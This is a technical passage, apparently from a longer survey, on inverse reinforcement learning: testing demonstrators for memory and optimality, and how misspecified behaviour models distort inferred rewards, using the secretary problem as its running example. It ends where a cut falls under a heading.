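A time-series test on the sequence of states and actions together isn't a substitute. The third-candidate searcher would pass it, although she doesn't follow a Markov policy. If the previous candidate was applicant 1, the present one is her second and she rejects. If the previous candidate came later and she rejected them, that candidate was her second, so she accepts the present one. Her action depends on the previous candidate's position but on nothing earlier, so the sequence of position-action pairs is a Markov chain.

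A rejection is also hard to interpret when the test is run on a joint sequence. *Assessing Markov Property in Driving Behaviors* (2025) applies the newer test to the trajectories of automated and human-driven vehicles. A trajectory combines the driver's decisions with the movement of the car and the surrounding traffic, and any of these could introduce a dependence on the past.

When a test finds nothing, the data may still contain memory. Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, built a simpler score. A random forest predicts the next observation from the current one, and a linear regression then checks whether earlier observations help to predict the forest's errors. Mysore added time-correlated noise to the observations in six simulated control tasks. The noise lowered the reward in 13 of 16 combinations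 of task and learning algorithm, but the score detected the problem in only 7 of the 16. The linear regression can also miss an effect that rises and then falls with the remembered quantity, because the rise and fall can cancel out.

Most of these tests are easiest to justify when the process behaves the same way at all times. *Inference for Functional Data under Markov Constraints* (2026) points out that without this assumption the number of conditional independences to test grows as the measurements become finer, and develops a shortcut for Gaussian processes. A searcher's records have few steps, so the learner can test each position separately, but the late positions have few observations because the searcher seldom reaches them.

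### Whether any objective explains the choices

Even a demonstrator without memory may make choices that fit no objective. Economists have a test for this in shoppers' purchases. Suppose apples cost 2 and pears 1 on the first day, and a shopper buys 4 apples and 2 pears for 10. On the second day the prices are reversed, and she buys 2 apples and 4 pears, again for 10. On each day she could have bought the other day's basket for 8 and spent the remaining 2 on more fruit. Each basket would therefore have to be better than the other, so no objective under which more fruit is always better fits her choices.

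Sydney Afriat's theorem turns this into a general condition. Let $\alpha_k$ be the prices and $\beta_k$ the purchases on day $k$. The purchases maximise some utility that increases in every good if and only if there are numbers $\phi_k$ and $\lambda_k>0$ with

$$\phi_s-\phi_k-\lambda_k\,\alpha_k^{\top}(\beta_s-\beta_k)\leq 0\quad\text{for all } k,s.$$

For the shopper, the two inequalities add up to $2\lambda_1+2\lambda_2\leq0$, which is impossible.

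Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, presents this theorem as a foundation for IRL. His main example is a radar that adapts to the movements of a drone. The drone's movements correspond to prices and the radar's responses to purchases. He contrasts this with classical IRL, which assumes that the agent is optimal and then looks for its reward. In his approach, the observer first tests whether the agent is optimal, and can choose the "prices" to make the test informative.

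The result is a set of utilities. Krishnamurthy argues that a single best estimate is useless here, because any increasing transformation of a utility explains the purchases equally well. The theorem also shows that if any increasing utility fits a finite set of purchases, then a continuous one with diminishing returns fits too, so a finite record can't show that the shopper's real utility lacks these properties.

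### Optimal stopping with several sets of stakes

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020; journal version 2023), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to stopping problems. An agent wants to know a hidden state $x$, such as which of two diseases a patient has. It starts from known probabilities $\pi_0(x)$, collects noisy observations at a cost, and decides when to stop and choose an action $a$, such as a diagnosis. The analyst watches the agent in several environments $m$. Observations have the same quality and cost in every environment, but the cost $s_m(x,a)$ of choosing $a$ when the state is $x$ differs.

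The analyst knows only $\pi_0$ and how often the agent chooses each action in each state, $p_m(a\mid x)$. The analyst doesn't need to know what the agent saw or how long it searched. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's theorem, which builds on work by the economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean, uses two sets of inequalities.

**No improving action switches** (NIAS) requires that the agent never do better by replacing one final action with another. For every environment $m$ and all actions $a$ and $b$,

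$$\sum_x p_m(x\mid a)\left(s_m(x,a)-s_m(x,b)\right)\leq0,$$

where $p_m(x\mid a)$ is how often the truth was $x$ when the agent chose $a$.

**No improving action cycles** (NIAC) compares environments. Suppose the agent had taken the information it gathered in environment 1 and used it in environment 2, used that of environment 2 in environment 3, and so on back to 1. Its total stopping cost must not fall. For every such cycle $m_1,\dots,m_l$, with $m_{l+1}=m_1$,

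$$\sum_{k=1}^{l}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p_{m_k}}\left[\mathbb{E}[s_{m_k}(x,a)\mid a]-\min_{a'}\mathbb{E}[s_{m_{k+1}}(x,a')\mid a]\right]\leq0 .$$

The analyst doesn't need to know the cost of gathering information. The cycle uses each environment's information exactly once before the exchange and exactly once after it, so the cost cancels out.

Suppose two diseases are equally likely and a misdiagnosis has loss $L_A$ in clinic A and $L_B$ in clinic B, whichever disease the patient has. The doctor is wrong 10% of the time in A and 30% of the time in B. NIAC requires $0.1L_A+0.3L_B\leq0.3L_A+0.1L_B$, so $L_A\geq L_B$. The analyst learns only that mistakes are at least as bad in A, where the doctor is more accurate. If the analyst knew from another source that mistakes are worse in B, it would conclude that the doctor isn't optimal.

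Data on search times narrow the answer. Suppose each observation costs 1, and she makes 10 on average in A and 4 in B. The 6 extra observations in A are worthwhile only if $0.2L_A\geq6$, so $L_A\geq30$. By the same argument, $L_B\leq30$. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy use inequalities of this kind for sequential hypothesis testing, where an agent collects observations until it is sure enough about which of several hypotheses is true.

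The first simulation of the method used three environments with 100,000 trials in each, and the true costs lay in the estimated set, as the theorem requires. The second used 100 environments, four hypotheses, costs drawn at random between 4 and 10, and ten million trials. To get a single estimate, the researchers chose the costs that satisfied the inequalities by the widest margin, with a penalty on large costs. The smallest error was 4.2% of the size of the true cost vector, which they describe as up to 95% accuracy. Guessing 7 for every cost would give an error of about 24%. They found the smallest error by trying different penalties and comparing the estimates with the true costs, which an analyst wouldn't know. The agents in both simulations were optimal, so the results measure how well the method recovers costs, but not how well it detects agents who aren't optimal.

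### What passing the optimality test leaves open

The test compares the agent's strategy in each environment only with the strategies it used in the others. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy say that an analyst who sees a finite number of strategies can't do better. This is a serious limitation when demonstrators follow rules of thumb. A searcher who never adapts her strategy will always pass, because comparing it with itself can't reveal a better one. For example, a searcher who uses the third-candidate rule whatever the stakes passes, although the best cutoff would win more often.

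The general inequalities also have a trivial solution, like the zero reward in Ng and Russell's problem. If the stopping cost is the same whatever the agent decides, every difference in NIAS is zero and the terms in NIAC cancel around the cycle. Because the inequalities are weak, the general test can fail only if the analyst restricts the costs. The version for hypothesis testing sets the cost of a correct decision to zero and that of a mistake above zero, and it also uses the search times. But it assumes that the agent follows a threshold strategy, stopping when it is confident enough in one hypothesis. Someone who stops after a run of disappointing observations violates that assumption.

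Memory can't be detected here either. The corresponding data for a secretary problem would be which applicant the searcher hired and which one was the best. Their joint distribution is the same for the third-candidate searcher and for the coin-tosser who copies her acceptance rates, because the chance that a hired candidate is the best depends only on the candidate's position.

With finite data, the analyst replaces the choice probabilities with observed frequencies, which may pass or fail by accident. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy bound the probability of such errors. Let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest total squared change in the frequencies that would reverse the verdict, and $K_{x,m}$ the number of trials with state $x$ in environment $m$. If the analyst initially gives optimality a probability of one half, the probability that the verdict is wrong is at most a constant factor times

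$$\exp\left(-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sum_{x,m}1/K_{x,m}}\right)$$

when the numbers of trials are equal. So a verdict is trustworthy if it would take a large change in the frequencies to reverse it. With two states, three environments, 1,000 trials for each combination and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the exponential is 0.19 and, once multiplied by the factor in front, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. With 10,000 trials, the exponential falls below one in ten million. A searcher in a laboratory will rarely provide that many.

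The theorem can be adapted to agents who are nearly optimal. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy suggest estimating an agent's costs together with how much it loses by its strategy. This loss is still measured against the strategies the agent has used, so the searcher with a single rule would appear to lose nothing.

### Predicting decisions on held-out data

The remaining check is to fit the model on some searches and predict the decisions in others. The learner should hold out whole searches, since decisions within one search are related. It should also hold out the latest searches if the searcher may still be learning.

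Kuchko (2025) argues in *DO-IQS* that a learner should predict the stopping region in stopping problems. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, but the optimal stopping region is unique. With five applicants, rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 for hiring at positions 1 to 5 give a stopping region of positions 3 to 5, and so do rewards of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. A learner can't identify which set of rewards the searcher has, but it can check whether her stops match the predicted region.

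Most decisions in a stopping problem are decisions to continue, which makes ordinary accuracy misleading. Kuchko therefore uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of actual stops and the share of actual continuations that the model predicts correctly. A model that always predicts "continue" scores 0.5, however rare stops are.

A model can have high balanced accuracy even when the demonstrator uses memory. In 100 searches, the third-candidate searcher accepts about 38 candidates and rejects about 180. An acceptance region of positions 3 to 5 correctly predicts all 38 acceptances and 150 of the rejections, for a balanced accuracy of 0.92. She doesn't follow any region, but most of her rejections are at positions 1 and 2, where she always rejects, so they are easy to predict. If the learner counts only positions 3 to 5, where she both accepts and rejects, the score falls to 0.5, the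 same as guessing. Her memory would be even harder to detect with a model that predicts acceptance rates instead of a region, because her rates on new searches will match the fitted ones apart from chance variation.

### DO-IQS and the running total

DO-IQS (Dynamics-Aware Offline Inverse Q-Learning for Optimal Stopping) is offline, meaning that it learns from recorded data without trying actions in the environment. It extends IQ-Learn, which learns a soft Q-function directly from demonstrations and derives both the reward and the policy from it. Kuchko splits the reward into a gain $g(s)$ for continuing and a gain $G(s)$ for stopping, after which the process enters an end state with zero value. The estimated stopping region is the set of states where the Q-value of stopping is at least that of continuing.

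For problems with few demonstrations, the method also learns a model of how the state changes, together with the Q-function. It adds artificial stopping points near the real ones because each demonstration contains only one stop. It gives the artificial points less weight and reduces that weight as training proceeds.

To deal with history, Kuchko adds a running total of past gains to the state,

$$Y_t=\sum_{t'\leq t}\gamma^{t'}g(s_{t'}).$$

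In each training step, the program computes the total from its current estimate of $g$, uses the enlarged state to update the Q-function and the model of the environment, and then updates $g$. A demonstrator whose choices depend on the past only through this total is Markovian in the enlarged state.

Kuchko uses the running total because the decision to stop compares $G$ with a sum that includes past gains. But under her own definition of the value, the demonstrator keeps these gains either way, so they cancel and the best choice depends only on the present state. The total matters for someone who forfeits past gains by stopping, or who lets sunk costs influence the decision, such as a searcher who refuses to settle after many expensive interviews.

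It could also represent the third-candidate rule. If the gain for continuing is the same for every candidate, the running total amounts to a count of the candidates so far. But because the total is built from the reward, the learner can count only by assigning the searcher a gain or penalty for each candidate she rejects. If she has neither, the learner could predict her decisions but would infer a false reward.

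Kuchko tested the method on simulated particles that move randomly in two dimensions. The stopping gain was the squared distance from the origin, and the gain for continuing was positive inside a circle and strongly negative outside it. She simulated 100 paths, used 30% of them to choose between models, and tested on 30 new paths. DO-IQS was only marginally better than the versions without the running total when the expert's decisions used only the stopping gain, and noticeably better when they also used the accumulated gain. This is expected if the running total captures the memory, but the 30 test paths contain only 30 stops. If a model predicts 80% of them, the standard error of that share is about 7 percentage points, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

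She also used two sets of machine failure records, one from a Microsoft guide to predictive maintenance and one from NASA on turbofan engines. Her methods did about as well as, or better than, an earlier method based on survival analysis, but she left out the DO-IQS results for the turbofan data because of poor performance. In both data sets, the "expert" was the failure itself, and the stopping time was set at or just before the breakdown. Because no demonstrator made decisions, these tests measure only how well the methods predict failures.

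## When a wrong model of the demonstrator gives a wrong objective

A searcher with five applicants who always rejects the first and accepts the next candidate passes all the checks in the previous section. Her choices don't depend on memory, some objective makes them optimal, and a model fitted to her early searches predicts her later ones without error. A learner still can't tell whether she wants only the best applicant and starts accepting one applicant too soon, or dislikes interviewing and starts accepting at the right time.

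### Stopping early by mistake or to save on interviews

If interviews cost nothing, her rule is a mistake, though a small one. She wins with probability 0.417, against 0.433 for the optimal cutoff.

Now suppose that each further interview reduces her payoff by $c$, where hiring the best applicant is worth 1. If she rejects a candidate at position 2, she always sees the third applicant, sees the fourth with probability 2/3 and the fifth with probability 1/2. That makes 2.17 further interviews on average, so rejecting is worth $0.433-2.17c$. Accepting is worth 0.4, which is better once $c$ exceeds about 0.015. Rejecting the first applicant is worth $0.417-2.08c$ and accepting is worth 0.2, so rejecting remains better until $c$ reaches 0.104.

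Her rule is therefore exactly optimal for any cost between about 0.015 and 0.104. If the prize is £20, that is 31 pence to £2.08 per interview. Someone in a laboratory could easily give up that much to avoid a few minutes of boredom, and the boredom would not appear in the record of her choices.

The difference matters if an assistant takes over her search and rejects the first two applicants. If her rule was a mistake, the assistant raises her chance of winning by 0.017. If instead each interview lowers her utility by 0.05, the assistant adds 1.08 interviews on average, and the 0.054 she loses from them outweighs the 0.017 she gains from a higher chance of winning.

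Other explanations fit too. As earlier sections showed, she may discount each interview slightly or dislike being forced to take a poor last applicant. Or she may believe that there are only four applicants, in which case the optimal rule is to reject one and take the next candidate.

### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a general version of this problem in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They describe a person by a reward and a "planner", a function that turns any reward into a policy. A planner is a behaviour model that the learner doesn't know in advance and has to infer along with the reward. The learner sees the policy, and any pair of planner and reward that produces this policy fits perfectly. For the early stopper, these pairs include the following:

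| How she chooses | What she wants | What would serve her best |
|---|---|---|
| Optimally | The best applicant, at a cost of 0.05 per interview | Her own rule |
| Stops one applicant too soon | The best applicant | Rejecting the first two |
| Optimally | To follow this rule for its own sake | Her own rule |
| Makes the worst possible choice every time | To break this rule | The opposite of her rule |
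| Follows the rule whatever she wants | Anything at all | Unknown |

The last three rows are absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner cannot exclude them by preferring simple explanations, if simplicity means the length of the shortest program that computes the planner and the reward. In the simplest pair that fits, running the planner on the reward produces the person's policy, so a program for the pair is also a program for the policy. A few more fixed lines turn the policy into any of the absurd pairs. One such pair gives a reward of 1 for each action the policy takes and 0 for every other action, and uses an ordinary optimal planner. The absurd pairs are therefore at most a constant number of lines longer than the simplest explanation, however complicated the person is. A realistic account of human biases and wishes may well be longer than the absurd pairs.

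The constant is negligible for a person's behaviour over a lifetime, but the early stopper's rule fits in one sentence, and the extra lines could be longer than the rule itself. The theorem therefore doesn't show that simplicity fails in her case. It also concerns only a general preference for short programs, and a learner that already knows something about people can dismiss the idea that someone always does the opposite of what she wants.

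Such knowledge doesn't help with the first two rows of the table, because people do find interviews tedious and do misjudge when to stop. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that a learner needs assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake, and that it can't get them by observing behaviour.

### Present bias and the timing of choices

Economists have found the same difficulty with present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now, beyond ordinary discounting. A person with this bias tends to put off unpleasant tasks. In *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2021), Paul Heidhues and Philipp Strack studied someone who decides each day, up to a deadline, whether to complete a task. Her net benefit from doing it is drawn afresh each day from the same distribution. The analyst sees when she does it but not the benefits.

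They proved that the probability of completing the task, if it is still undone, rises towards the deadline. Conversely, they proved that for any data in which this probability rises, and any degree of present bias, some distribution of benefits reproduces the data exactly. This holds whether people foresee their own future bias or are unaware of it.

For example, suppose someone has two days to file her tax return and files on the first day 20% of the time. Perhaps filing takes anywhere from 0 to 10 hours, with all durations equally likely, and she counts an hour of work tomorrow as only 40% of an hour today. Tomorrow's expected 5 hours then feel like 2, so she files today only if it takes less than 2 hours, which happens 20% of the time. Or perhaps she has no bias, and filing takes 2 hours on one day in five and 6 hours on the others. The average is 5.2 hours, so she files on the first day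 only if filing takes 2 hours that day. A reminder might help her in the first case and would only annoy her in the second.

The result depends on the analyst knowing nothing about the benefits. If the analyst could see how long filing took each day, it would be hard to explain why an unbiased person waited on a day when filing took 3 hours and was expected to take 5 the next day. Secretary experiments reduce this problem because the experimenter sets the prize and knows the chance that each candidate is the best, but the searcher's private costs remain hidden.

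### When a wrong model still gives a usable reward

A learner may not need the exact reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate asked which errors in the behaviour model leave the inferred reward good enough. Let $f$ be the behaviour model that the learner assumes and $g$ the one that the demonstrator really follows, each a function from rewards to policies. If the true reward is $R^*$, the learner observes the policy $g(R^*)$ and settles on some reward $R_H$ with $f(R_H)=g(R^*)$. Let $R_1\equiv R_2$ mean that two rewards are equivalent for the learner's purpose. Then $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if

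1. $f(R_1)=g(R_2)$ implies $R_1\equiv R_2$,
2. $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can produce,
3. $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$ implies $R_1\equiv R_2$, and
4. $f$ and $g$ are different.

Condition 1 means that the learner always infers a reward equivalent to the true one. Condition 2 ensures that it never observes behaviour that is impossible under its model. Condition 3 requires that the model would have worked if it had been correct, which excludes cases in which the demonstrator happens to avoid exactly the rewards that the model fails to distinguish.

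They used two kinds of equivalence, in which two rewards either have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, rank all policies in the same order. For example, two early stoppers with interview costs of 0.03 and 0.08 have the same optimal policy, which is to reject one applicant and take the next candidate. But they would choose differently between hiring the first applicant, worth 0.2, and waiting at least until the third, worth $0.433-3.17c$ at interview cost $c$. Waiting is worth 0.34 at the lower cost and 0.18 at the higher, so only the searcher with the lower cost would wait.

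A lemma describes every tolerable error. If $f$ meets condition 3, it is robust to $g$ exactly when $g(R)=f(t(R))$ for some change of reward $t$ that always leads to an equivalent reward. The demonstrator has to behave as the learner's model would predict for a slightly different but equivalent reward. Applied to the three standard models, this gives:

| Learner's model | Errors that preserve the ranking of policies | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
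|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann | A wrong $\beta$ | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong $\alpha$ | No simple description |

A wrong $\beta$ only rescales the reward, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. No other error in the Boltzmann model preserves the whole ranking for every reward.

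Under the optimality model, any error about the demonstrator changes the inferred objective, because the model uses only which actions are optimal in each state. The Boltzmann model also uses how often the demonstrator takes each action, and errors in these frequencies do not change the optimal policy as long as the best action remains the most frequent.

At position 2, with free interviews and $\beta=10$, the Boltzmann model predicts that a searcher who wants only to win accepts a candidate 42% of the time. If she really accepts 45% of the time, and behaves as predicted elsewhere, the learner infers that hiring the second applicant is worth 0.413 instead of 0.4. Continuing is worth 0.433, so the learner still finds the correct cutoff. If she accepts 60% of the time, the inferred value is 0.474, which is more than the value of continuing, so the learner wrongly concludes that she should accept.

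Under these definitions, a model fails if the learner would go wrong for even one possible reward, so an optimality model that "tolerates nothing" may still give the right objective for some imperfect demonstrators. The definitions also cover only the environment in which the learner observed the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate proved that none of the three models can guarantee the right optimal policies once the transition probabilities change, even if the demonstrator fits the model perfectly.

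### Other behaviour models, and demonstrators with memory

In their long 2024 article, Skalse and Abate looked at wider classes of behaviour models and found reasons to expect a similar pattern, so a better model may not tolerate more error. Suppose a model is continuous, meaning that small changes in the reward produce small changes in the policy, and that multiplying a reward by a positive constant never changes the policy. Then shrinking any reward towards zero leaves its policy unchanged, so by continuity that policy must equal the policy for a reward of zero. Every reward therefore gives the same policy, which makes the model useless. A useful continuous model must respond to the scale of the reward, as the Boltzmann model does, and would then naturally tolerate errors in a parameter that acts like scale.

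They also proved that no continuous model can both produce every policy that takes all actions with positive probability and give two rewards the same policy exactly when those rewards rank all policies alike. A continuous model that can produce all these policies must therefore either give different policies to some rewards that rank policies alike, or give the same policy to some rewards that rank them differently. In the second case, the model is not robust to any misspecification.

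None of these results treats memory directly, since all their policies depend only on the present state. Skalse and Abate leave non-Markovian environments to later work. The theory represents a demonstrator with memory only by her average frequencies in each state, and, as shown earlier, some Markov policy always reproduces those frequencies.

The searcher who takes the third candidate has an apparent acceptance rate of 0 at positions 1 and 2, 0.5 at position 3, and above 0.5 from position 4 on, however many applicants there are. (The zeros violate condition 2, but Skalse and Abate expect sensible algorithms to treat them as small positive probabilities.) With 20 applicants, the optimal rule rejects the first seven. Her most frequent choice at positions 4 to 7 is to accept, which is wrong, so the Boltzmann fit doesn't recover the optimal policy.

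With 20 applicants, a program that optimises the fitted reward starts accepting at position 3 or 4, depending on chance variation in her record at position 3. It wins 25% of the time if it starts at position 3 and 31% if it starts at position 4. She wins 27% of the time, and the optimal rule wins 38%. The program can therefore do worse than she does, whereas with five applicants it always did better.

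### How large the error can be

Two rewards are either equivalent or not, so equivalence can't distinguish a slightly wrong reward from a badly wrong one. The ordinary distance between two lists of rewards doesn't help much either. Doubling a reward can move it far away without changing how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

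Skalse and Abate therefore used a distance called STARC. It first removes from each reward everything that cannot affect how it ranks policies, namely potential shaping and shifts of reward between possible next states that leave the expected reward unchanged. This leaves the smallest reward that differs from the original only in these ways. STARC then scales both rewards to length 1 and takes half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

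Suppose a person chooses among three cafés with true rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and a learner infers 3, 0 and 2. Both lists put the same café first, but the STARC distance between them, computed by subtracting the average from each list and rescaling, is 0.65. STARC is a demanding measure because it penalises errors that matter only if the person's favourite café closes.

With this distance, Skalse and Abate proved three negative results.

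**Small errors in the policy.** They showed that no continuous behaviour model guarantees a distance below 1 when the demonstrator's policy differs slightly from the predicted one. The proof uses rewards close to zero. With $\beta=0.01$, a searcher who wants to hire the best applicant accepts a candidate at position 5 with probability 50.25%, and one who wants to avoid hiring the best accepts with probability 49.75%. A learner would need about 40,000 decisions at that position for this difference to reach twice its standard error.

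The long article acknowledges that demonstrators with such rewards are unlikely. Requiring the reward to have a certain overall size doesn't exclude them, because the theorem in the shorter article covers any set that includes all rewards of one fixed size, and potential shaping can give a reward that size without affecting behaviour. To exclude them, the learner has to assume that the part of the reward that affects behaviour is large compared with the noise. This is reasonable for a searcher who clearly favours some choices.

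If the learner assumes a discount factor of $\gamma_1$ while the demonstrator uses $\gamma_2$, the distance between the inferred reward and the demonstrator's reward can be 0.5 or more, however close the two factors are. Skalse and Abate describe rewards that far apart as nearly orthogonal, though a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

The reason is potential shaping. The added terms $\gamma_1\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ cancel under the discount factor $\gamma_1$, so the learner can't detect them, but under $\gamma_2$ they leave

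$$(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\sum_t\gamma_2^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$$

apart from a constant that depends only on the starting state. Nothing limits the size of $\Phi$. If the factors are 0.95 and 0.94 and $\Phi$ is 1,000 in some state, every visit to that state brings an undeserved bonus of about 10, before discounting.

The same holds if the learner's transition probabilities are slightly wrong. Suppose the commuter's direct train breaks down one morning in a thousand, but the learner assumes it never does. The data then place no limit on the reward for a breakdown, so a reward of minus a million fits them as well as a reward of plus a million. In the real environment, the first lowers the direct line's average reward by 1,000 points and the second raises it by 1,000.

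These theorems show that some reward consistent with the data is far from the truth, but not that a learner will choose it. A learner biased toward small or simple rewards would not give a breakdown a value of a million. However, Skalse and Abate showed that if the rewards a learner can't tell apart lie up to a distance $\delta$ from each other, then whatever its bias, the true reward could be at least $\delta/2$ away from its choice. The bias helps only if the true reward is also of the kind it favors.

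*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which a wrong discount factor does no harm. When the reward function rewards only one transition, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal. The secretary problem is a more useful case. If the learner fixes the reward for rejecting at zero and attaches rewards only to hires, potential shaping is impossible, because any potential would show up as a reward for rejecting. Assuming a discount factor of 0.95 per interview for a patient searcher then distorts the reward only slightly, as an earlier section showed.

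Fixing the reward for rejecting at zero does not rule out interview costs. A cost of $c$ per interview is equivalent to a bonus of $c$ for each interview she avoids, so it raises the value of hiring at position $i$ by $c(5-i)$. The learner would infer a preference for early hires. That objective is equivalent in this problem, but it could mislead the learner in another problem where early hires don't save interviews.

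### When small errors stay small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2023) shows that small, adversarially chosen errors in the model of the demonstrator can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But it also proves that, under certain assumptions, the reward error is at most proportional to the model error.

The main assumption is strong log-concavity, which requires the log-likelihood, as a function of the reward, to curve downwards at no less than some fixed rate. The log-likelihood then peaks sharply at the best-fitting reward, so a small change in the data can't move that reward far.

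The Boltzmann model with $\beta=10$ shows when this holds. Suppose the value of continuing is known, and the searcher's real acceptance rate is one percentage point above the model's prediction. If the predicted rate is 50%, the inferred reward for hiring is wrong by 0.004. If it is 1%, the error is 0.07. The assumption fails for the third-candidate searcher at positions 1 and 2, where the estimated rewards go to minus infinity and the likelihood has no maximum.

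Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity usually holds. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward fits the data best, which potential shaping normally prevents, and they measure errors in the reward by ordinary distance. These are fair objections to the result as a general guarantee, but they are weaker for a small problem in which the learner fixes the reward for rejecting and knows $\beta$, because the best fit is then unique wherever the searcher sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects.

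But a guarantee for small errors doesn't help when the demonstrator model has a large error. Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta=10$, a searcher who wants the best of five applicants accepts a candidate at position 3 about 92% of the time, whereas the third-candidate searcher accepts half of them. Even a bound proportional to that gap allows a large error in the reward inferred for her.

In *Human Irrationality: Both Bad and Good for Reward Inference* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with many kinds of systematic bias by changing the equation that defines optimal values. When the learner treated a biased person as merely noisy, it inferred rewards less accurately than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. But it could learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one if it modelled the bias correctly.

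The early stopper shows how irrationality can help the learner infer an objective. If she is known to be optimal and always accepts at position 2, the learner can infer only that her interview cost lies between 0.015 and 0.104. Suppose instead that she is known to follow the Boltzmann model with $\beta=10$ and accepts at position 2 on 60% of occasions. The log-odds of accepting are then 0.405, which must equal $10\,(0.4-0.433+2.17c)$, so her cost $c$ is 0.034. The learner can compute the cost because how often she errs depends on how much better one option is than the other.

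This precision depends on knowing the bias. With $\beta=5$ the same 60% implies a cost of 0.053, and with $\beta=20$ a cost of 0.025. The theorem that a wrong $\beta$ is harmless assumes that the learner can rescale the whole reward. With that freedom, a learner that assumes $\beta=10$ when the truth is 5 would infer a prize of 0.5 and a cost of 0.026, which are in the right ratio. If it instead fixes the prize at 1 and looks only at position 2, the error in $\beta$ makes the inferred cost wrong.

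### Information that breaks the tie

Fixing the payoffs can also expose the error if the learner looks at all positions. Suppose the experimenter pays only for hiring the best applicant, so the value of each hire is known, and assume again that $\beta=10$. If the demonstrator accepts at position 2 60% of the time because interviews cost 0.034, the model predicts that she also accepts the first applicant about 19% of the time. If she instead has a special liking for the second applicant and interviews are free, it predicts about 7%. Over 100 searches, that is 19 acceptances against 7, enough to distinguish the two explanations clearly. A wrong $\beta$ would also be detectable, because she would accept at position 3 about 85% of the time with $\beta=5$ and a cost of 0.053, compared with 96% with $\beta=10$ and a cost of 0.034.

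This uses the form of the Boltzmann model to interpret her mistakes. If a searcher never makes random mistakes, knowing the payoffs does not narrow the range of possible costs.

**Several environments.** Changing the stakes, as in the previous section's test for optimality, can also separate costs from mistakes. Suppose the experimenter multiplies the prize by ten. An interview that cost between 0.015 and 0.104 of the old prize now costs between 0.0015 and 0.0104 of the new one, too little to justify accepting at position 2. Every searcher who stopped early only to save on interviews should now wait for the third applicant, while a searcher who follows a fixed rule won't change.

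If she waits, a cost is the natural explanation, but a larger prize may also make her think harder about when to stop. If she doesn't, her cost may have grown with the prize, for example because interviews make her anxious about losing. To interpret the experiment, we have to assume that her cost and her way of choosing stay the same when the prize changes. Without such an assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies again, because a policy for both prizes is still a single policy, and the same absurd pairs fit it.

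**Stated preferences.** The learner can also ask the searcher, for example, whether she would rather win with probability 0.4 now or with probability 0.433 after about two more interviews on average. If she prefers to stop, her early stopping seems to reflect a wish to avoid more interviews. If she prefers to continue, it looks like a mistake, because she has turned down what she says she wants. Giving her the probabilities and the expected number of interviews removes one common source of error, since she doesn't have to work them out herself.

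Learning from people's answers also requires a behaviour model, because people can misunderstand probabilities or give the answer they think the experimenter wants. But these errors are likely to differ from those they make while searching. Skalse and Abate recommend combining IRL with other sources of data, and cite Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who trained programs to play Atari games using both demonstrations and people's comparisons of short clips.

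The searcher's understanding of the task is worth checking in the same way. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) showed that a learner can go badly wrong if it is mistaken about which options a person had. If the searcher believes there are four applicants, asking her how many she expects would reveal this, but no number of searches with five applicants could.

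## Giving the model the demonstrator's memory

Once a learner has found that a searcher's choices depend on memory, it can add what she remembers to the state. The searcher who always takes the third candidate seemed to choose at random at position 3 only because the state left out how many candidates she had seen. With that number included, her rule is a deterministic Markov policy. Qiao and Beling knew that a single MDP can express the cutoff, candidate-count and successive non-candidate rules, but they describe its state space as "exponentially larger" and used the small one.

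### Three facts are enough for the three rules

The state space grows exponentially with the number of applicants if the state records the whole history. Applicant 1 is always a candidate, and each applicant between the first and the current one may or may not have been one. A candidate at position $i\geq2$ can therefore have $2^{i-2}$ different histories. Adding the single history at position 1 gives $2^{N-1}$ states, which is 16 for five applicants and about $6\times10^{23}$ for 80.

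But the three rules depend on only three numbers: the current candidate's position $i$, the previous candidate's position $p$, and the number $c$ of candidates so far, including the current one. The cutoff rule uses $i$, the candidate-count rule uses $c$, and the successive non-candidate rule uses $i-p-1$, the number of non-candidates since the previous candidate. Rejecting moves the searcher from $(i,p,c)$ to $(j,i,c+1)$ with the same probability as before, $i/(j(j-1))$, so the enlarged process is still an MDP.

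If the previous candidate was applicant 1, the current one must be the second candidate. If the previous candidate was at $p\geq2$, the count can be anything from 3 to $p+1$. Adding up the possibilities gives

$$N+\frac{N(N-1)(N-2)}{6}$$

states. With five applicants that is 15, only one fewer than the number of full histories. (The two histories that merge are those in which the fourth and fifth applicants are both candidates and exactly one of the second and third was.) With 80 applicants it is 82,240, which a computer can solve in moments.

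There is too little data to learn a separate reward for each state. On average only about five candidates appear among 80 applicants, so 100 searches yield at most about 500 decisions for 82,240 states. If every state had its own reward, the prior would determine nearly all of the rewards. The learner therefore has to share information between states, for instance by letting the reward depend only on the count. If it already knows which kind of memory to look for, it can also leave one fact out of the state. Keeping only position and count gives 3,161 states, as does keeping only position and previous position.

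### The rule becomes Markovian, but the objective is still wrong

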